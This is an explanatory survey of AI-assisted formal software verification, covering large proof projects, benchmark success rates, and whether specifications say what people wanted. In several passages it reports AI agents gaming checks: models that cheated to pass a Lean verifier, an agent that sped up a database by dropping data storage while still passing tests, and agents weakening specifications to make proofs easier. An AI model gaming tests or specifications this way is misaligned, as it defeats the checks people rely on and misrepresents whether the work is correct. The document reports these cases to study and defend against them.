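Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far, a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. It concerns libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes arbitrary data to the library. Anthropic and Theorem wanted proofs that cover every possible input, whereas a fuzzer tries only as many as it has time for.

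EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

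The specifications came from the existing fuzz tests, so nobody had to describe what each library was for, which makes the project an unusually good case for short specifications. The proofs, by contrast, were far too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at around 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Keles puts the total at a billion.

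Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Such bugs naturally turn up when an agent tries to prove that a program never crashes. If the agent can't complete the proof, it has to find out why, and sometimes the reason is an input that crashes the program.

For comparison, Kleppmann puts the effort behind the seL4 proof at 20 person-years, and Erfan and colleagues put it at 11. The comparison makes Claude's result look better than it is, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel did what its specification required, which is a much stronger result than never crashing. A library that always returned the wrong answer could pass Anthropic's check. The project did include some stronger proofs. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard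 for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal account of Python's behaviour. In a test on more than 1.7 million random programs, it agreed with the standard Python interpreter 99.95 percent of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

The guarantees also have limits that users of these libraries might not expect. They apply only to the chosen entry points, so a function that no fuzz test reaches could still crash. The proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time, so they don't cover race conditions like the one in Ann's account. They also assume a fixed amount of memory, a particular model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, while most servers use x86 processors. They don't cover faulty hardware or libraries that the program loads while it runs. Some proofs apply only to code that Claude repaired, so anyone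 using the old version isn't protected. Anthropic could not prove some programs, and it is publishing specifications for those too.

Other groups have since announced proofs about compiled programs. Leip describes one for a program on x86, whose instructions are much harder to model than RISC-V's. That work used AI models guided by human experts. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents used over three million lines of Lean to verify the messaging app Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports 6.5 million lines and adds that the proof covered a test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library.

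### Success rates on benchmarks

The people behind these projects chose their own targets and could drop the ones that failed. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, so its results include the failures. Zhao and colleagues took 77 textbook algorithms, such as sorting and finding the shortest route through a network, and had experts write matching specifications for Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs). The models had to write the code and any proof the verifier needed. They received the error messages and could try again, up to 8 times for GPT-5.3 Codex and 15 times for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers then used another language model to judge whether the accepted programs used the requested algorithm.

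| Share of the 77 tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, accepted by the verifier | 49.4% | 14.3% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, also the requested algorithm | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, accepted by the verifier | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, also the requested algorithm | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

The models did best in Dafny, where the solver does much of the proving. In Verus they often failed to write valid code, and in Lean they had trouble finding the right proof steps and sometimes invented them. Half of GPT-5.3 Codex's Lean programs that passed the verifier failed the second check. In some, the model had cheated, and in others it had used a simpler algorithm than the task asked for. A slower sorting algorithm still produces a sorted list, so using one is a defect only if the specification includes speed.

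Models succeed much more often on easier tasks. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark with success rates of over 80 percent in Dafny and 40 percent in Verus, and attribute these higher rates to the benchmark's many simple problems. In the study by Erfan and colleagues, the small open model Gemma 4 31B wrote code that passed Dafny's verifier on 10 of 11 programming-contest problems. The models in that study wrote their own specifications, so the researchers also ran ordinary tests to catch trivial specifications.

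These rates don't describe what AI can do now. The models tested are older than those behind the autumn's proofs, and they had only 15 attempts at a task, whereas a team of agents can work for weeks. The languages may also rank differently now. A solver helps a model that is bad at proofs, but an agent that can write millions of lines of explicit proof needs a solver less and can use Lean or Rocq, relying on a small kernel instead.

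### Kleppmann's prediction a year later

On December 8, 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Until then, proofs for most software would have cost more than the bugs they prevented. Kleppmann expected AI to make proofs far cheaper, and AI-written code to increase demand for them because they would let people skip human review. He hoped that developers would eventually ignore AI-written code as they ignore the machine code that compilers produce, and suspected that culture would soon be a bigger obstacle than technology.

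At the time, a specialist still had to guide the agents. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps on its own but needed a human project manager. Category Labs spent four person-weeks in July 2025 writing a proof about transaction fees by hand, and the company now wouldn't be surprised if agents could do more than 95 percent of that work. Together with lean-zip and the autumn's proofs, this supports the prediction about cost.

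Interest in verification has grown as well. Keles, who also expected verification to become mainstream, thinks it has, citing many new companies and public discussion by the people behind the leading coding agents. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) reports a large rise in online searches for verification over two years and names AI coding as the main cause, partly because agents leave developers with programs they don't understand.

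Most organisations in LeadDev's survey still review AI-generated code by hand, so the prediction about human review has not come true yet. Developers also use formal methods to find bugs without verifying the whole program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case from Anthropic, where Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions, but also gave reviewers more to read. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, call the fixes good news but point out that they don't show that the rest of the code is correct.

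## Whether a specification says what was wanted

If a bank's specification for transfers required only that the total of all balances stay the same, a program that does nothing would pass verification. If Ann tried to send Ben 30 euros, neither balance would change, but the verification result would still be correct because the program meets the specification.

The argument for specifications therefore depends on its third premise, that the specification states what people wanted. Specification fidelity is the degree to which it does. The blog post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* distinguishes programs that break their specification from cases where the specification itself was wrong.

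### Four ways to verify a faulty program

Even if every part of the trusted base works, a faulty program can pass verification in four ways:

- Nothing substantial is specified. If the transfer has no postcondition, the verifier checks only basic matters, such as whether the program always finishes.
- The specification is too weak. It holds for the right program but also for wrong ones, such as the transfer that does nothing.
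- The specification states the wrong thing. If the shop's formal rule compares the total before the discount with 50 euros, the verifier accepts the faulty program and rejects the correct one.
- The fault lies outside the model. If the power fails after the program has reduced Ann's balance but before it has increased Ben's, 30 euros disappear. A proof that assumes every transfer runs to the end doesn't cover this.

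One more line in the postcondition would rule out the program that does nothing, but somebody would have to add power failures to the model before any postcondition could protect the 30 euros from one.

### Empty and weak specifications

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran a published pipeline in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each of 164 simple programming tasks ten times. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9 percent had one that referred to a separately defined specification. On two other sets of tasks, 2.7 and 2.3 percent of accepted programs had a postcondition of that kind.

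Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference doesn't prove a specification empty. The postcondition "the result is twice the input," written beside the code, fully specifies a program that doubles a number but fails their check, while a separately defined rule that is always true would pass. The 94.7 percent figure for missing postconditions is stronger evidence, because a program without a postcondition has no guarantee about its result. Even this figure may reflect the pipeline more than the model, since the example in the pipeline's prompt has no postcondition either. Most of the code was fine, with 92.6 percent of the programs passing the benchmark's basic tests, but verification added little to what those tests had already shown.

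In the researchers' own pipeline, every verified component must refer to a separate specification. On one Rust benchmark, 11.5 percent of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests, as did 14.8 percent on another. Poor specifications are a plausible cause, but so are errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

On the second benchmark, the researchers also tested the specifications. They turned each postcondition into a small program and ran it to see whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

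| Fully verified programs | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed the hidden tests | 229 | 14.8% |
| Passed the hidden tests but not every check on the specification | 781 | 50.6% |
| Passed both | 535 | 34.6% |

The 781 programs in the middle row are a problem for anyone who wants to read specifications instead of code. These programs passed the tests, but their specifications apparently didn't match the tasks. A later agent could replace the code with something worse, and the verifier might accept it.

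Agents that try to make a program faster are especially likely to exploit a gap like this. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes an agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The result was useless but passed the tests. A test that writes a value and immediately reads it back can't detect this, because the value is still in memory. A formal rule that every read returns the last value written could have the same gap. Closing it would require a rule that data survive a restart and a model that includes restarts.

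Agents also sped up lean-zip, the verified compression library, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change. According to Lorica, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of test data in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust program took 5.77. The theorem that decompression restores the original data would also hold for a program that returned its input unchanged. Such a program would be extremely fast, so someone still has to measure how small the compressed files get.

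### Specifications that state the wrong thing

Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark that tests whether language models translate mathematics faithfully. The model received a deliberately false step, which said that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model's Lean version had the same numbers in the same places but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A reader could easily check the numbers and overlook the one symbol that made *x* a natural number.

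A specification can also copy a defect from the code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty C programs with their written requirements and had them write specifications for checking the code. The models weren't told that the programs were faulty. Each model's specification matched the requirement and exposed the fault for only about a quarter of the programs.

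The faulty program passed verification in 185 of 2,709 attempts, or about 7 percent. In 111 of these, the specification described what the faulty code did, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the fault. When the models received the requirement and a correct program, the program passed in only 18.5 percent of attempts. If half of all programs were faulty, then at these rates about 27 percent of the programs that passed would be faulty. The models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so agents that reason at length may do better.

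Wang and colleagues tried the obvious precaution of having the model think about the requirement before it saw the code, and the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose only from 676 to 680. Adding several rounds of feedback from the verifier and an AI judge raised it to 799, or 29.5 percent. In both versions the model eventually saw the code, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if one agent wrote the specification and another wrote the program. At the shop, that separation would stop the specification from copying the code, but it wouldn't help if both agents misread the owner's request in the same way.

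Specifications can also be too strict. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is in the second position. A specification is too weak if it accepts any position containing 20, and too strict if its precondition requires every number to be larger than the one before, which excludes this list. An overly strict postcondition mostly wastes time, since correct programs fail verification, but an overly strict precondition is more dangerous because the program can do anything with a list that contains repeats and still pass verification.

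Agarwal and colleagues had agents write specifications for 581 programming contest problems. They tested the specifications on the contests' official cases and on inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with specifications that passed for 77.8 percent of the problems, while the other leading models reached 51.1 to 57.8 percent. Newer models probably do better, but these problems were unusually well defined. Unlike the shop owner's request, a contest problem states exactly which inputs are allowed and which outputs are correct.

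### Faults outside the model

When an agent reads an existing program and writes a formal version of it, any proof applies only to the formal version. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case in which researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Claude returned essentially the specification from the research paper behind Etcd's method. This specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. A formal model of ZooKeeper, a similar system, kept old votes in memory that the real program overwrites. Across the leading AI models, such specifications scored almost 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

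For the same reason, Tolmach and Klaus don't regard the 16 fixes to Anthropic's software kit as evidence that the rest of it is correct. Formalising code is a good way to find bugs because it forces people and models to spell out their assumptions. But Claude's formal version is an interpretation of the code, so it might leave out what happens after an error, for example, and the proofs would still succeed.

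One recommendation is to translate the code into a model with a conventional program that follows fixed rules, so that correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it. An easier check is to run the model and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results. This catches some differences but doesn't prove that the two are equivalent.

Even a proof about the real code depends on assumptions about everything around it. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems whose developers had proved important parts correct. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols, which supports the case for proof. Most were where the verified code met unverified code, such as code that handled files or network messages. Those boundaries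 are probably a good place for a reviewer of a verified system to start.

### Whether people can judge a formal specification

Someone who reads the specification instead of the code has to notice when the specification is wrong. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each specification described how a robot team should move in a simple game of capture the flag, using signal temporal logic, which states what must be true and during which period. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey it.

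Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average. Answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

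Participants did no better when they saw the rules in English or as a decision tree, so unfamiliar symbols don't seem to have been the main problem. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The same habit would mislead a reader of the bank's specification. If she imagines a proper transfer, she sees that the total stays the same and approves. To find the gap, she has to imagine a program that obeys the specification but does something she doesn't want.

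The participants had little training and the game was artificial, so the 45 percent is weak evidence of how well a developer would judge rules for her own program. Training may not be an easy remedy, though. *STL*, a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), tried active learning, and its full title describes the logic as "still tricky".

People with more training make fewer mistakes but still make many. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied linear temporal logic, a related language common in verification. The project began at a research talk where the speaker made a mistake while explaining the logic, and neither the speaker nor most of the audience noticed.

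| Wrong answers | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translating a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translating English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

One common misunderstanding was about the word "until". In this logic, "red until green" requires the green light to come on eventually. About half of the students in 2021 showed signs of thinking that a light that stays red forever would satisfy the formula. A developer who misread "the order stays open until the customer pays" in this way would think it allowed orders that nobody pays for, although the formula rules them out.

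People made about half as many mistakes when reading formulas as when writing them, which supports having agents write specifications and people read them. But Greenman and colleagues only asked participants to say what a formula means. Siu and colleagues asked theirs to work out what a formula allows, and anyone who approves a specification has to do both.

Kaufman and Murali give another example of how much a reader can miss. The function in their example should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A language model wrote an assertion that checks the answer only when it is "yes", so a function that always answers "no" would pass. The assertion also ignores pairs of equal numbers, even though their difference is zero. Only 18 percent of the participants who saw a wrong assertion for this function rejected it, whereas participants rejected about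 half of the wrong assertions overall.

In follow-up sessions, ten programmers explained their thinking aloud. They did better with assertions they could compare with the function's description clause by clause. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. This suggests writing one formal rule per requirement, in the same order as the prose, although nobody in the study tested that.

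Experts in a subject can also have trouble telling whether a formal definition is right. For *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) had agents translate 20 research papers on economics and computation into Lean, including 14 that Garg had co-written. The project also includes four partly translated papers and some shared definitions, and totals 986,391 lines. Lean checks the proofs, so people only have to confirm that the definitions and theorems match the papers. One definition concerns Thompson sampling, a method that chooses each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Garg writes that it isn't obvious to people unfamiliar with Lean, Garg included, whether this definition is right.

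Somebody has to check the library's definitions as well as the theorems. For example, one theorem states that a certain function is convex, and what that means depends on how the library defines "convex". Garg built a dashboard that shows the original and formal statements side by side but reports that people have used it little. In most cases, an AI judge has checked the translation instead.

These results weaken the case for specifications but don't make code review look better, because reviewers also miss about half of the planted defects in code. Suppose 6 of the shop's 60 rules are wrong and the reviewer notices half of them. The verifier will then keep enforcing the other three on every agent. But because the rules rarely change, she can spend a whole day on them or pay a specialist to read them, which she couldn't do for 30 code changes a day.

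### Software without a precise specification

In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds objects that most software has no precise specification. Dodds thinks a good specification is mathematically simple, stable and easy to reason about, describes a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings, and has the agreement of designers and users. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and the cores of operating systems have specifications like this, and they are also the best-known successes of verification. Web browsers and word processors don't have one, and Dodds believes it may be impossible to write a coherent specification for them.

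The PDF format has an official standard, but many real PDF files break it. Users blame the program that can't open a file, not the one that created it, so every PDF reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Galois spent several years formalising the format, but the resulting specification describes neither what existing readers do nor what everyone agrees they should do.

Dodds also says that clients, when asked whether a system should allow some behaviour, often reply that they have never thought about the situation. Making proofs easier to produce won't change that. Dodds writes, "Even Claude can't tell us what to want," and so expects people to get stuck once AI has verified every compiler.

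The objection is convincing for complete specifications, but less so for partial ones. Nobody can define a web browser in a formula, but "this program never makes a memory error" is precise and applies to browsers too. Dodds accepts this and regards an ordinary test as a small partial specification that is immediately useful. At the shop, a developer could prove that no discount ever raises a price and that no customer pays twice. People could then stop looking for those two kinds of defect, but they would still have to read the code, or trust somebody else's reading, for everything the properties leave out, including the delivery rule.

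A reviewer who reads the code has the same difficulty, and can't say whether it is right if the owner has never decided which total counts. Dodds's clients get tired of being asked about unforeseen situations, but the shop's owner needed to be asked that question. If an agent picks an answer without asking her, she loses the chance to decide.

### Checks on a specification

Some checks stop an agent from weakening a specification to make its proof easier. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude to verify 37 complex algorithms, many within hours or a few days. A person approves the preconditions and postconditions, and a tool then locks them. The tool also locks every definition these conditions rely on, because loosening a definition would weaken the specification without changing its text. Other tools reject unproved assumptions,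 including axioms.

Locks and bans can't help if the specification was already wrong when it was approved. That risk was smaller for these algorithms, because the research literature already defines what they should do. Requiring the agent to supply at least one input that satisfies the precondition would also catch impossible assumptions, such as the one in the theorem about 3^*x* = 5.

A specification can also be checked by translating it back into prose. *New open tool*, by fernanda, describes a program called claimcheck that has a language model do this without seeing the original requirement, then compares the translation with the requirement and flags differences. In Garg's similar method, one model translates the Lean code back and another judges whether the result matches the paper. Garg warns that the judge may share the translator's mistakes, since both are instances of the same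 agent. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, AI judges missed 26 percent of the faulty specifications that tests had exposed.

Back-translation also works poorly when the original request is ambiguous. If the formal rule uses the total before the discount, a model might translate it as "Delivery is free when the order comes to at least 50 euros." That matches the owner's request almost word for word, so comparing the two would reveal no problem.

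Concrete examples are harder to misread. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with 110 Dafny programs in which ordinary test cases reliably exposed weak postconditions, even when the code had passed verification. This works because Dafny uses only a method's specification, not its code, when it checks a test that calls the method. For example, a test might start with 100 euros in Ann's account and 50 in Ben's, transfer 30 from Ann to Ben, and assert that Ben now has 80. If the specification requires only that the total stay the same, Dafny can't prove that Ben has 80, so the test fails and shows that the specification is too weak.

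Examples also suit people who can't read formulas. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people sample behaviour alongside a specification, and asking them to choose among several specifications instead of approving a single one. For the shop, an agent could write down both readings of the delivery rule and have a solver look for a basket on which the readings disagree. With a 10 percent discount code, they disagree for goods worth between 50 and 55.55 euros. The owner could then decide what a customer with 52 euros of goods should pay. The method works only if an agent thinks of the second reading, and the agent that wrote the faulty code did not.
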